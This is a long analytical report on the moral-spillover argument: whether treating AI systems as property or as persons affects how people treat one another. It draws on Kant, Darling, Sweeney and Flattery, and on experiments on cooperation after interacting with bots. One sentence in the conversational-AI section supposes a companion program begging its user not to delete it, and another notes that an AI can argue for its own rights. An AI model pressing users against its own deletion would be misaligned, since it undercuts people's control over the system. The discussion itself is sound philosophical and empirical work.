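# Whether treating AI systems as property or as persons changes how societies treat people: the moral-spillover argument

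## The argument and the terms it depends on

The moral-spillover argument holds that how a society treats AI systems changes how its members treat each other. In its best-known form, the argument is that when a society lets owners do whatever they like to machines that talk and act like people, its members get used to treating people the same way. This worry doesn't depend on whether the machines can suffer. Supporters of a rival form fear that a society that treats machines as persons will take people less seriously.

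When a father shouts at a voice assistant and calls it stupid for playing the wrong song, nobody supposes that he has hurt it, but it is less clear what his daughter learns from hearing him. Severson, a researcher interviewed for MPR News' *Alexa, are you safe for my kids?* (2017), warned parents that young children look to them for cues on how to treat both the device and other people. In the Washington Examiner's *Alexa, teach my child to be polite, please* (2018), a mother overhears her four-year-old ordering Alexa, Amazon's assistant, about and wonders whether that is a problem, given that Alexa is a machine. David Levy, who argued for robot rights in 2009, wrote that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept such behaviour towards humans, even if engineers build the robot to feel nothing. Sweeney (2022) quotes this passage in *Why Indirect Harms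 do not Support Social Robot Rights* to dispute it.

Levy feared a form of what psychologists call moral spillover. In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) define it as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviours from one setting to another, for instance from one being to another. They mostly ask whether concern for humans and animals might extend to AI, whereas the argument about the shouting father runs from AI to humans and animals. To cover both directions, this report uses "moral spillover" to mean a change in how people regard or treat one kind of being that results from how they regard or treat another kind.

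### Property, legal persons and moral status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes property as a general term for the rules that govern access to and control of things of value. Private property assigns particular things to particular owners, who may use and manage them as they please and keep others out. Lawyers often break ownership down into a bundle of entitlements (to possess, use, lend, sell, destroy) and a duty not to use the thing harmfully. Here, property means a thing that an owner may use, sell, alter or destroy, within limits set by law. Those limits can be tight. For example, someone may own a protected historic house but not be allowed to demolish it.

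A legal person is anything that lawmakers and courts treat as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that most legal systems distinguish subjects, who hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold none, and that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has addressed the question.

Legal persons are either natural or juristic. A natural person is a human being, whose basic rights rest on what humans are and whom the state recognises rather than creates. A juristic person is a non-human legal person, such as a company, that the law creates and gives some rights for practical reasons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) follows the usual account in crediting the idea of a juristic person to a commentary on church law that Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250. He held that a monastery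 could have certain rights, but that they differed in kind from a man's because it had no soul. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Aguirre heads, draws a similar contrast between "thin" personhood (owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued) and the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes the vote and free speech. The line between them is blurred in the United States, where companies can spend money to influence elections. The contrast still shows why "personhood for AI" is ambiguous, since someone who uses the phrase may want something like a company registration or something like citizenship.

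Moral status is different from both. Something has moral status if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. When a museum punishes someone for slashing a painting, it does so for the sake of the owners and the public, not because anyone thinks the canvas has been wronged.

Legal personhood, property status and moral status are separate, as the examples of a company, a dog and an enslaved person show. A company is a legal person that can own a factory and be sued in its own name, yet investors buy and sell it through its shares. Hardly anyone thinks it matters for its own sake. If the directors wind it up, only the staff, creditors and shareholders have grounds for complaint. A dog is also property, and Alexander and colleagues list a pet dog, along with a car, as something that is not a subject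 of the law. But most people accept that the dog's pain is a reason not to hurt it, regardless of what anyone else would gain. Enslaved people had the same moral status as their owners, but slaveholding states allowed them to be bought and sold, often while the courts punished them for crimes as they would punish free people.

Calling something property or making it a legal person does not settle whether it matters morally. An AI system today is property and not a legal person, and people disagree about its moral status.

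### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument that owning humanlike machines hardens people needs five premises:

1. Classing AI as property licenses conduct towards it that law or custom forbids towards persons.
2. AI resembles people or animals in ways that trigger social responses.
3. Conduct that people practise on the likeness carries over to the real thing.
4. The carry-over is large and lasting enough to alter a society's norms or its law.
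5. Changing the status of AI is the right remedy.

The claim about property is less secure than it looks. It seems the safest of the claims because an owner may insult, reset or delete a program at will, but many people who shout at an assistant only have permission to use the software and do not own it. If they would shout whatever the software's legal status, then that status is not what allows the shouting, and changing it may not stop them.

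The moral-spillover argument depends on AI systems resembling people, because people often mistreat ordinary property without anyone worrying about their character. Sweeney notes that when children see their parents thump a frozen laptop, we need not conclude that they will think it acceptable to thump people. For a child to draw that lesson from the treatment of a robot, she argues, the child must already class robots with humans in at least some respects. Supporters respond by pointing to anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human traits such as feelings or intentions to things that are not human. Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) starts from people's tendency to anthropomorphise robots that interact with them socially. Researchers who use the "computers are social actors" framework, which Manoli and Pauketat summarise, hold that speech, responsiveness and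 doing human jobs are enough to make people automatically attribute social capacities to a machine.

Sweeney accepts that the feelings are real but doubts that they have the effects Darling expects. In her account, people treat a social robot as a mechanical object that also plays a fictional character. A cinema audience can weep at a character's death and laugh about it minutes later, and she expects distress at a damaged robot to pass in much the same way. She and Darling therefore disagree about what kind of response a robot triggers. Carry-over is much more likely if people respond to robots as they do to pets than if they respond as they do to films.

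From here on, "carry-over" means spillover in one person's behaviour, from dealings with AI to later dealings with people or animals. It might work by practice, as when the father grows coarser through shouting, or by example, as when the daughter copies him. When the conduct is cruel, the premise becomes the cruel habits argument: cruelty to something resembling a living being makes people crueller to living beings.

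The argument requires that abusing a robot changes the person who does it. This is easily confused with the claim that abuse is a sign of a character the person already had. For example, a participant in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people respond to the abuse of robots, thought that someone who wants to treat a robot badly "likely also would want to treat people poorly". That may well be true, but if abuse is only a sign, protecting the robot removes a warning without reducing the danger to humans.

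How to respond to spillover is a separate question from whether it occurs. Darling explores limited legal protection for robotic companions, modeled on laws against animal abuse. A robot with that protection would still be property, as a dog is. Someone else might accept that spillover occurs but prefer a simpler remedy, such as assistants that respond only to polite requests, or parents who mind their language.

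### The dilution argument

The opposing case has the same shape. The dilution argument is the claim that giving AI systems the standing of persons weakens the standing or rights of humans, and its premises match the others one for one:

1. Classing AI as a person gives it, or the firms behind it, rights and powers that now belong to people and their organisations.
2. AI resembles people in ways that make a small grant of rights hard to contain.
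3. What AI gains in standing, people lose.
4. The loss is large and lasting enough to alter a society's norms or its law.
5. Keeping AI as property, under the control of people who answer for it, is the right remedy.

Writers who hold this view do not all have the same loss in mind. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that humanising robots further dehumanises real people, meaning that it leads others to see or treat those people as less than fully human. She also argues that it encourages bad decisions about allocating resources and responsibility.

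Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, is concerned with the power AI systems would gain from rights. AI systems can be copied, so if they had the vote they would soon outnumber human voters, and an AI that ran a company would gain the rights companies already have. He thinks small grants of rights will grow because people anthropomorphise AI far more readily than they do companies, and because an AI can argue for its own rights. The second reason seems weaker to me, since a company's lawyers can also argue for its rights.

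Others argue from the precedent of corporations. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) call corporate rights the best legal analogy for robot rights, and argue that their most important effect has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argues that AI companies can avoid accountability even without a new statute, because they claim their systems' output as protected speech when someone tries to regulate it, but blame the machine or the user when it causes harm. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review's online edition, reports that the records behind Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood suggest some legislators believe that non-human persons dilute human rights.

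Both arguments rest on the resemblance between AI and people, and their causal claims could both be true. Abusing machines might harden people, and granting machines personhood might lead to people losing their rights. If so, a society would want rules that forbid the abuse without giving the machine standing of its own, which is roughly how anti-cruelty laws work for dogs. Hoel and Aguirre leave little room for such rules because they regard almost any right granted to AI as the start of a slippery slope, but a rule against smashing robots in front of children need not give the robot a right.

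### One person's behaviour and a society's institutions

Bryson says the harm she describes occurs at both the individual and the institutional level. These effects are different, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for the other. An example of individual carry-over is the daughter speaking more rudely to a classmate. Institutional spillover is a change in a society's customs or laws, as when a school stops correcting rudeness or a court lets a firm blame its software.

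Even if an experiment proved that people who had just insulted a chatbot were ruder to the next person they met, it would still be unclear whether the rudeness lasted until the evening and how other people responded to it. Teachers correct children, employers dismiss staff who abuse customers, and a habit that alarms enough people can lead to stricter manners than before. Small effects in many people may add up, or other people's reactions may cancel them. Laws also change through legislatures, courts and lobbying, where the average citizen's attitudes are one influence among several.

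A person's attitudes may not even affect their own conduct. Manoli and Pauketat discuss the intention-action gap, the difference between what people mean to do and what they do. Someone may sincerely believe that sentient AI deserves moral concern but never vote for a law to protect it. They also sort spillover by level, from individual to group, but the examples in their table are all things that a single person could do, such as giving blood or eating vegan food, so this is not the distinction between persons and institutions.

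The inference fails in the other direction as well. Schneier includes among his cases Air Canada's argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. If it had accepted it, customers would have lost a remedy against the airline without any change in anybody's character, and an experiment on manners would not have detected the loss.

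### If the machine feels nothing, and if it might

Someone who is certain that AI feels nothing can hold either argument without contradiction, because the harm in both falls on people or animals. Philosophers call a duty indirect when it concerns one being but is owed to another, as Kant thought of our duties regarding animals. The father owes it to his daughter, and perhaps to himself, not to shout at the speaker.

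Whether cruelty to machines carries over to people depends on what people believe about the machines, even if the belief is false. Sweeney points out that we believe an animal's cries come from pain but do not believe this of a robot's. This makes it harder to argue that cruelty to robots carries over to people than that cruelty to animals does. She limits her case to present conditions and says it would need reassessment if people came to believe that robots might feel pain. A machine's moral status, however, depends on the facts about the machine. A society could therefore become callous by abusing machines it wrongly believed were suffering, or it could wrong machines that did suffer with no effect on how its members treat each other.

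If some AI systems do have moral status, abusing them is wrong even when it doesn't affect how people treat each other, and the spillover argument becomes an additional reason against abuse rather than the only one. The dilution argument changes more, because refusing these systems rights would harm them, and that harm would have to be weighed against the harm to people from granting the rights. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, considers systems whose moral status nobody can determine. Granting them full rights risks sacrificing human interests for things that have no interests, while withholding rights risks gravely wronging them. Hoel and Aguirre recognize this problem, and one of their recommendations is to build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel says people could then deny it personhood and remain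 morally consistent.

### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Property status licenses abuse | Statutes, court rulings and terms of service | Whether people would behave better if AI had another status |
| AI triggers social responses | Experiments and observation of how people talk to machines, pity them or hesitate to damage them | Whether the response outlasts the encounter |
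| Conduct carries over | Experiments that assign people at random to treat a machine well or badly, then record how they treat a person | What years of the same conduct do, above all to children |
| Carry-over alters norms or law | Histories of slaveholding societies and of the treatment of animals; studies that follow a population for years | Whether a pattern that involved living victims would recur with machines |
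| A change of status is the remedy | Comparisons of places or periods with different rules | Whether a milder measure would have done as well |

A correlation between abusing machines and abusing people would be weak evidence of carry-over, since an aggressive temper could cause both. Surveys that ask people whether they expect carry-over measure what people expect, not whether it happens. Research on machine consciousness bears on what people owe to AI. It bears on the causal premises only to the extent that it changes what people believe, so it belongs in none of the rows.

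The most direct evidence for the dilution argument is legal. The history of corporate personhood shows what happened to workers, consumers and voters when an earlier kind of non-human person acquired rights, and court cases show whether firms manage to shift blame onto their software. Bryson's claim about dehumanization is psychological, so it calls for experiments. Researchers would have some participants deal with a humanized machine and others with a plain one, then measure how fully human the participants consider other people to be.

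## Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, applied to machines

Philosophers applied the cruel habits argument to animals long before social robots existed, and those who now apply it to machines usually take it from Immanuel Kant. He discussed animals in the ethics lectures he gave at Königsberg in the 1770s and again in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), his last work on ethics. Both times he concluded that people owe animals nothing directly but that cruelty to them is still wrong. His reasons differed slightly between the two, and the difference matters for machines.

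Kant did not publish the lectures himself. Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* (1930) is an English translation of a text that a German editor compiled from three students' notebooks. Other sets of notes survive, including one under the name of Collins. In *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, Camenzind (2021) compared the notes on animals and found that they agree closely, but warns against relying on their exact wording because Kant never authorised the notes.

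### Why Kant thought people owe animals nothing directly

In Kant's ethics, people have duties only to beings with dignity. Such beings are ends in themselves, and nobody may treat them merely as a means. Humans have this dignity because they are rational. Korsgaard notes in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant identifies our humanity with our rational nature. Kant accepted that animals feel pain, but he didn't think this was enough to give them a claim on anyone. He told his students that animals are not self-conscious and exist merely as a means to an end, which is man.

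Kant's example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. If a human servant had done the same, he would deserve a reward, so by analogy the master ought to keep the dog until it dies. A master who shoots it because it can no longer work breaks no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge". He does damage his own humanity, which he has a duty to show towards other people. Kant called such duties indirect.

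Kant's argument depends mostly on the analogy between animals and people. Animals behave in ways that resemble human loyalty or parental care, and by responding well to this resemblance people practise what they owe each other. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant warns that the same resemblance leads people to mistake a duty regarding an animal for a duty to the animal, a confusion he calls an amphiboly. *Kant on our duties regarding animals* argues explicitly that the analogy looks like a moral insight but is also the source of this confusion.

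Many readers find this account of animals hard to accept. *Kant's treatment of animals* defends the ordinary view that animals matter directly because they can suffer, and rejects Kant's ethics because it conflicts with that view. This objection doesn't apply to a machine that feels nothing, so in this respect Kant's argument suits such machines better than it suits animals.

People who reject Kant's view of animals can still use his argument. Wolf (1998) points out that Jeremy Bentham, who put the capacity to suffer at the centre of ethics, also recommended overcoming cruelty to animals to cultivate a general benevolence.

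### What cruelty does to the cruel person

Kant made two claims about the effects of cruelty to animals, one about feeling and one about conduct, and they need different evidence. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he writes that such cruelty dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering", and so weakens a natural disposition that is useful to morality in dealings with other people. In his lectures he says that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He illustrates this with William Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), which follow a tormentor of animals until he becomes a murderer and is executed. The claim about conduct is now often called the brutalisation argument. *Brutalisation Argument*, published by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, adds that Kant's view of animals probably involves more than this argument.

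Someone can lose sympathy for others without treating them worse. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, cites Kant's example of a benefactor who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering but helps them out of duty. The reverse is possible too. A boy who has found that shouting at a voice assistant gets results may start shouting at his sister, while feeling as sorry as ever when she cries.

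Svoboda also disputes the usual reading of Kant, on which cruelty to animals matters only because it makes people more likely to wrong each other. He argues that on that reading Kant would only be giving advice, whereas Kant plainly writes of a duty. Svoboda thinks the duty is to oneself, because each person must try to develop a virtuous character and knowingly causing unnecessary harm works against that. On this reading, the master does wrong in shooting his dog even if he is kind to people for the rest of his life.

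Critics often complain that Kant's argument rests on shaky psychology, and Camenzind replies that this is true only of the lectures. That reply seems too generous to Kant, because the claim that cruelty dulls fellow feeling is also psychological. Appealing to a duty to oneself does remove the prediction that other people will suffer later, but the moral-spillover argument depends on that prediction.

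Some of Kant's examples fit the prediction badly. He told his students that England kept butchers and doctors off juries because the sight of death had hardened them. In the same passage he excused scientists who experimented on living animals, because their aim was praiseworthy, but condemned similar cruelty for sport. If exposure to suffering hardens people, it should harden the scientist whatever his aim. Kant's distinction makes much more sense as a judgment of people's reasons than as a forecast of their behavior. He also remarked that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, which makes cruelty a sign of character rather than a cause of it.

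### From animals to robots

Kant had a separate account of lifeless things. In his lectures he says that people should not destroy objects that are still useful, because someone else may want them, but that they need not consider the object itself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he adds that wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature, such as crystals, weakens the disposition to love something apart from its use. Neither reason gives special protection to a machine that looks alive, so a rule against destroying useful objects would cover a robot dog and a dishwasher equally.

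Applying the rule for animals to the robot dog relies on its resemblance to a living dog. In the lectures, however, Kant says that we have duties regarding animals if their acts are analogous to human acts "and spring from the same principles". A robot's whimper may sound like a dog's, but it comes from a designer's decision about how the robot should respond when hit. Anyone who extends Kant's argument to robots therefore has to drop the requirement of shared principles and hold that outward likeness is enough to affect how people behave.

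Most of those who make the extension accept this. In 2011 one of them, Anderson, wrote that Kant's argument becomes stronger the more a machine resembles a human being in how it works or looks. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, quotes her view and sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Regularly mistreating robots that seem sentient makes people more likely to mistreat humans.
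2. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect.
3. So people ought not to mistreat such robots.

Flattery assumes that the second step is true and treats the first as crucial. The first step is a claim about cause and effect, so philosophy alone can't settle it.

In 2009, David Levy rejected the analogy with animals as a basis for robot rights, arguing that animals can suffer and robots cannot. He worried instead that parents who scream at a robot set a bad example for their children, which could do harm even if the shouting had no effect on the parents. But a child who sees the robot as another appliance may learn nothing from this about how to treat people. Parents might also be able to prevent the effect by explaining that the robot is a machine, although an explanation would not stop a child from copying their tone of voice.

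Darling, in a paper presented in 2012 and published as a book chapter in 2016, draws directly on Kant. She writes that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, that this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions", and that our actions towards non-humans reflect our morality. Like Kant, she shifts between treating cruelty as a sign of bad character and as a cause of it, but only the causal claim gives a reason to protect the robot.

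She also has an argument that does not depend on whether abusing robots affects how people treat each other. In a longer abstract, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2012) in *Silicon Rights*, she suggests that people who project emotions onto robotic companions may want to protect them, much as they want to protect animals they care about. If enough people demanded it, legislatures could pass laws like those against animal abuse. She calls this analysis descriptive.

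### The dinosaur workshop

Darling's best-known demonstration was at the LIFT conference in Geneva in 2013. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) calls it a "torture session". In Flattery's account, groups of participants spent about 45 minutes with robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos. After a break, Darling told each group to punish its Pleo. The participants were uncomfortable and resisted to varying degrees. She then told them to destroy the robots, and everyone refused.

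The workshop illustrates how readily people become protective of a machine, but it isn't evidence that this changes how they treat other people. Darling had no comparison group, and nobody recorded how the participants treated others afterwards. Pity, embarrassment in front of the group and dislike of breaking an expensive toy may all have contributed to their reluctance. Because they refused to destroy the dinosaurs, the workshop also can't show how destroying them would have affected anyone. Darling treated the question as open, and YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015) quotes her as saying she would like to find out whether robots can change people's habits of empathy.

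If anything, the participants' behaviour suggests that carry-over could be benign. Kant thought the effect ran both ways, and told his students that tender feelings towards animals develop humane feelings towards people. Coghlan and colleagues asked in a 2019 paper whether social robots could make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals. If habits formed with machines carry over, the overall effect on a society depends on how most people treat their machines most of the time. The good done by a thousand owners who look after robot pets might outweigh the harm done by a few vandals. Flattery allows that some robots might improve people's characters, and mentions Moxie, a robot meant to help children develop socially and emotionally, but thinks it is too early to judge the results.

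### Whether it matters that robots feel nothing

Johnson and Verdicchio object that arguments like Darling's neglect the fundamental difference between animals and robots, which is that animals suffer and robots do not. This is hard to dispute as a reason to care more about dogs than about robot dogs, but it is an incomplete objection to the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people, because Kant's argument depends on what cruelty does to the person who is cruel. Flattery replies that someone who keeps kicking stray dogs despite their cries may wear down his own aversion to causing pain. If a robot's cries provoke the same aversion, kicking the robot could wear it down too, whether or not the robot feels anything.

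Sweeney's version of the objection is stronger because it concerns what people believe about robots rather than what robots feel. On her view, someone who smashes a robot he believes cannot feel is not getting used to hurting things that can. An actor may pretend to stab a colleague with a retractable knife every night, but nobody expects this to make him more willing to commit murder.

She also denies that research on animal abusers supplies the missing evidence. This research links cruelty to animals with violence towards people, but it has not shown that one causes the other, and a lack of empathy could explain both. Flattery concedes that the direction of cause is unknown, but answers that abusing animals may still entrench an existing lack of empathy. That is possible, but it is a conjecture about animals that he extends to robots by analogy, so it adds little to the case.

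Flattery mainly replies that people's moral reactions often don't depend on what they believe. In MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, Darling likewise says that people treat robots as though they were alive while knowing perfectly well that they are machines. Flattery cites several studies in support. In two experiments from 2007, Bartneck and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. Riek and colleagues (2009) found that people who watched videos of robots being treated harshly felt more empathy for the humanlike ones. Darling and two colleagues found in 2015 that people felt more for small robot bugs when a story gave the bugs emotional lives.

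Flattery adds two public episodes from the same year. Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, which staggered and scrambled to regain its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, though Flattery says nobody thought Spot could suffer. People also mourned hitchBOT, a simple hitchhiking robot, after someone dismembered it.

This evidence makes it hard to maintain that people stop reacting this way when they believe a robot is not sentient. However, Flattery is inferring, reasonably but without a measurement, that the people in the studies "almost certainly" believed this. Some of them may have been unsure. Coghlan and colleagues help his case by arguing that people's empathy in the studies does not show that they thought the robots were alive.

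### What the reactions leave behind

Sweeney can accept all of this. Her theory, fictional dualism, is that people treat a social robot partly as a fictional character, so she predicts that they will feel sorry for a robot they know to be a machine. Studies in which people pity robots don't count against her, because she and Flattery both expect the pity. They disagree about what happens to a person who repeatedly ignores that pity.

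Flattery thinks that repeatedly suppressing a moral reaction weakens it. People rarely have time to deliberate before they act, so they rely on quick reactions to signs of distress. He fears that someone who has learned to ignore a robot's cries will respond less to a human's. But people may learn to tell the two apart. A surgeon gets used to cutting into patients but may still wince when her son grazes his knee. Whether ignoring robots makes people less responsive to humans is an empirical question, and Flattery rightly observes that the central claims of fictional dualism are empirical too.

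His point about belief is a stronger objection to another reply. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* argues that Kant encourages people to exploit an analogy between humans and animals that he considers mistaken, and that it would be more consistent to advise them not to draw it. Applied to robots, that would mean reminding users that they are dealing with a machine. Boden and colleagues also want a robot's machine nature to be transparent, but their aim is to stop manufacturers from exploiting vulnerable users. Flattery doubts that transparency would prevent carry-over. Someone who can see a robot's circuits through a clear panel may still flinch when it whimpers.

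When he wrote, Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Sweeney compares the question with the long dispute over violent video games, where research has not established that playing them causes real-world violence. Flattery answers that a robot has a body and a game character does not, so people may react to a robot more as they do to an animal. His answer is reasonable for robots, but it makes the argument harder to apply to chatbots, which have no bodies.

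### Conversational AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns machines that people can touch or watch move. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, gives three reasons why people bond with robots: they are physically present, they seem to act on their own, and designers give them expressions that people associate with feelings. A chatbot on a screen is not physically present, so if presence matters as much as Flattery suggests, insulting a chatbot should affect people less than kicking a robot dog.

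Chatbots pose another difficulty for Sweeney. A toy dinosaur is plainly a pretend animal, and a film character suffers according to a script whatever the audience does. A chatbot, by contrast, responds to what its user has just said. It may also do real work, so a customer who bullies an airline's chatbot into a refund gets a real refund. Sweeney's argument from belief is also much weaker for people who are unsure whether such systems have feelings.

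The comparison with fiction is therefore less convincing for conversational AI than for a toy robot, but that alone does not make Kant's argument more convincing. Kant feared the effects of ignoring visible suffering, and a chatbot that answers an insult with a polite apology shows very little suffering. Abusing it may not dull anyone's sympathy, but it could still teach people that they can be rude without consequences. That is closer to Levy's worry about manners than to Kant's about compassion. A companion program that begged its user not to delete it would be a better test of Kant's claim.

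### Whether the argument supports robot rights

Flattery uses "rights" broadly, to include protection by social custom as well as by law. Ordinary property law would not provide the protection he has in mind, because it lets people smash their own robots, though not a neighbour's. A rule based on the Kantian argument would bind owners too, as laws against animal abuse do.

Some philosophers object that rights of this kind are not really rights. Gunkel complains that Darling would protect robots only for our sake and so treats them as instruments. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots have no moral status, so protecting them for people's benefit does not wrong them. The reply is fair, but it depends on that assumption. If a system did have interests, a law written solely for people's benefit might permit serious harm to it in private, provided the harm did not affect how the owner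 treated people.

A more practical difficulty is that many things make people more likely to treat others badly, and nobody proposes to ban them all. Flattery mentions drinking and stressful jobs such as policing. He answers that protection could be limited to the robots that most resemble people and animals. But this limit does not show that abusing those robots does more harm than drinking does. A legislature would want to know roughly how large the effect is before restricting what people do with their own property.

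Flattery's own criticism is that people do not have to build robots that seem sentient. Manufacturers create the risk by making them, whereas animals exist anyway. Someone who accepts the Kantian argument should therefore, other things being equal, prefer to make robots seem less sentient, a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance". He allows exceptions, such as a lifelike robot that could provide health care a plainer one could not. If carry-over is real, changing the machines' design would prevent it more directly than changing their legal status.

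### What an experiment would have to show

A useful study would randomly assign participants to treat a machine harshly, kindly or neutrally. Without the neutral group, a finding that the kind group later behaved better than the harsh group would not show whether kindness had improved behavior or harshness had worsened it.

Researchers would then need to measure sympathy and conduct separately. They could record how participants react to another person's distress and, in a different task, whether participants are helpful or rude to someone. Duller reactions with no change in conduct would support what Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* but not his prediction in the lectures. To test Sweeney's objection, researchers could vary how lifelike the machine is and ask participants whether they think it feels anything. Carry-over among participants who are confident that it feels nothing would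 be strong evidence against her objection.

It would also help to include a group that damages an ordinary object, such as a printer. If people in this group become just as rude, the cause may be anger or the permission to break things rather than the machine's resemblance to a living being.

Testing Levy's argument would require an experiment on observers, in which children watch an adult shout at a robot or an appliance and researchers later record how the children speak to other children. Any such study would have to use mild behaviour and harmless measures because, as Flattery notes of research on violent games, ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers find out whether participants will go on to assault someone. Researchers would also have to follow the same people for months, since a single session can't test his idea that regularly suppressing reactions wears them away.

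## Experiments on whether behaviour towards AI carries over to people

Flattery argued from how people react to robots because he knew of no study that measured how those people then treated humans. Several research groups have now measured this, mostly in two-stage experiments. Participants first deal with a partner whom the researchers describe as either an AI or a human, and then with another partner they believe is human. The researchers assign the descriptions at random, so if the two groups treat the second partner differently, the description is the likely cause. The researchers don't ask anyone to abuse a machine, so these experiments test the cruel habits argument only indirectly.

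*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans in matched tasks. Participants were less generous to artificial agents, for instance when deciding whether to share a sum of money, and felt less guilt about wronging them. The difference in generosity was medium to large by psychologists' usual standards. The review found no significant difference in how much participants trusted their partners or how satisfied they were with the interaction. These findings concern how participants responded to their immediate partner, whereas carry-over requires an effect on how they treat the next person.

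### Harsher ratings of a stranger's work

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 1,261 participants. Each participant spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo, and the best captions could win a $25 bonus. The partner was always GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, but some participants believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. GPT-4 had slightly different instructions when it played Alex so that it would write more like a human. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

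Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average (d = 0.24). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the other group would rate Taylor higher than a random person from the AI group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Guessing from a participant's rating which partner they had worked with would therefore be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

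The second experiment repeated the result. The difference was again 0.24 when participants thought Taylor would see the rating, and 0.21 when they thought only the researchers would. These figures come from the 526 of 761 participants who passed a comprehension check, but the pattern was the same with everyone included. The researchers also ruled out some mundane explanations. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from both conditions equally funny, so the AI group had not simply seen better jokes. The two groups were also equally likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

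It is less clear what carried over. In the first stage, people who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding, treated their partner more as a tool and showed less warmth. They were no less polite, however, so the difference was not the rudeness that worries parents whose children shout at Alexa. Tey and colleagues think the demanding attitude carried over to Taylor. It may have, but they randomly assigned only the partner's label, not the participants' attitude, so something else about believing in an AI partner could have produced both the demands and the low ratings.

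The experiments also had no group that skipped the first stage, so they can't show whether working with an AI made people harsher or a few friendly minutes with Alex made them kinder. If Alex made them kinder, working with the AI did no harm in itself, and the harm would come from dealing with people less.

### Cooperation with a new partner

The largest experiments on carry-over use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds with a partner described as a bot or a human. The partner was always a computer program, and it followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always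 defect, choose at random, or copy the participant's last move (tit for tat). Each participant then played another ten rounds with a new partner who really was human.

Harrell and Traeger expected behaviour to carry over from one partner to the next in two ways. In what they call behavioural spillover, people pass on the treatment they received, so a selfish first partner makes them more selfish with the second. In emotional spillover, people feel less empathy for a bot than for a human, and this reduced empathy carries over to the second partner however well the bot behaved.

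They found both. In Study 1, with 2,053 people, the odds of cooperating with the new human were 0.48 times as high after a supposed bot as after a supposed human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so someone who would cooperate in 50% of rounds after a human partner would cooperate in about 32% after a bot. In Study 2, with 2,118 people, the odds were 0.74 times as high, which lowers the same 50% to about 43%. These figures describe the change for a typical individual in the researchers' statistical model, and the gap between the group averages would be somewhat smaller.

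Study 2 gives the more credible estimate. In Study 1, participants who had met a bot were more likely to doubt that their second partner was real, so some may have treated that partner as they would a bot. They also played the second stage with people from the same condition, so low cooperation by one partner could reduce cooperation by the other. In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of condition. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the effect was smaller but still present.

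The first partner's strategy mattered at least as much as its label. In Study 2, the odds of cooperating with the new human were 1.93 times as high after tit for tat as after random play, and 1.60 times as high after constant cooperation. Both benefits had faded by the middle of the second game. Participants whose first partner had always defected cooperated normally at first, but had fallen behind by the fourth round and stayed behind. Good and bad behaviour carried over about as strongly from bots as from supposed humans. Label and strategy had independent effects, so their odds ratios can be multiplied. Someone who had just played with a tit-for-tat bot would at first have odds of cooperating about 1.4 times those of someone who had just played with a supposed human who chose at random (0.74 × 1.93).

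This complicates the moral-spillover argument because behavioural spillover depends on how the machine treats people, whereas the argument is about how people treat the machine. These bots also followed simple rules and did nothing humanlike, so some carry-over seems to need much less resemblance to people than is assumed in the argument.

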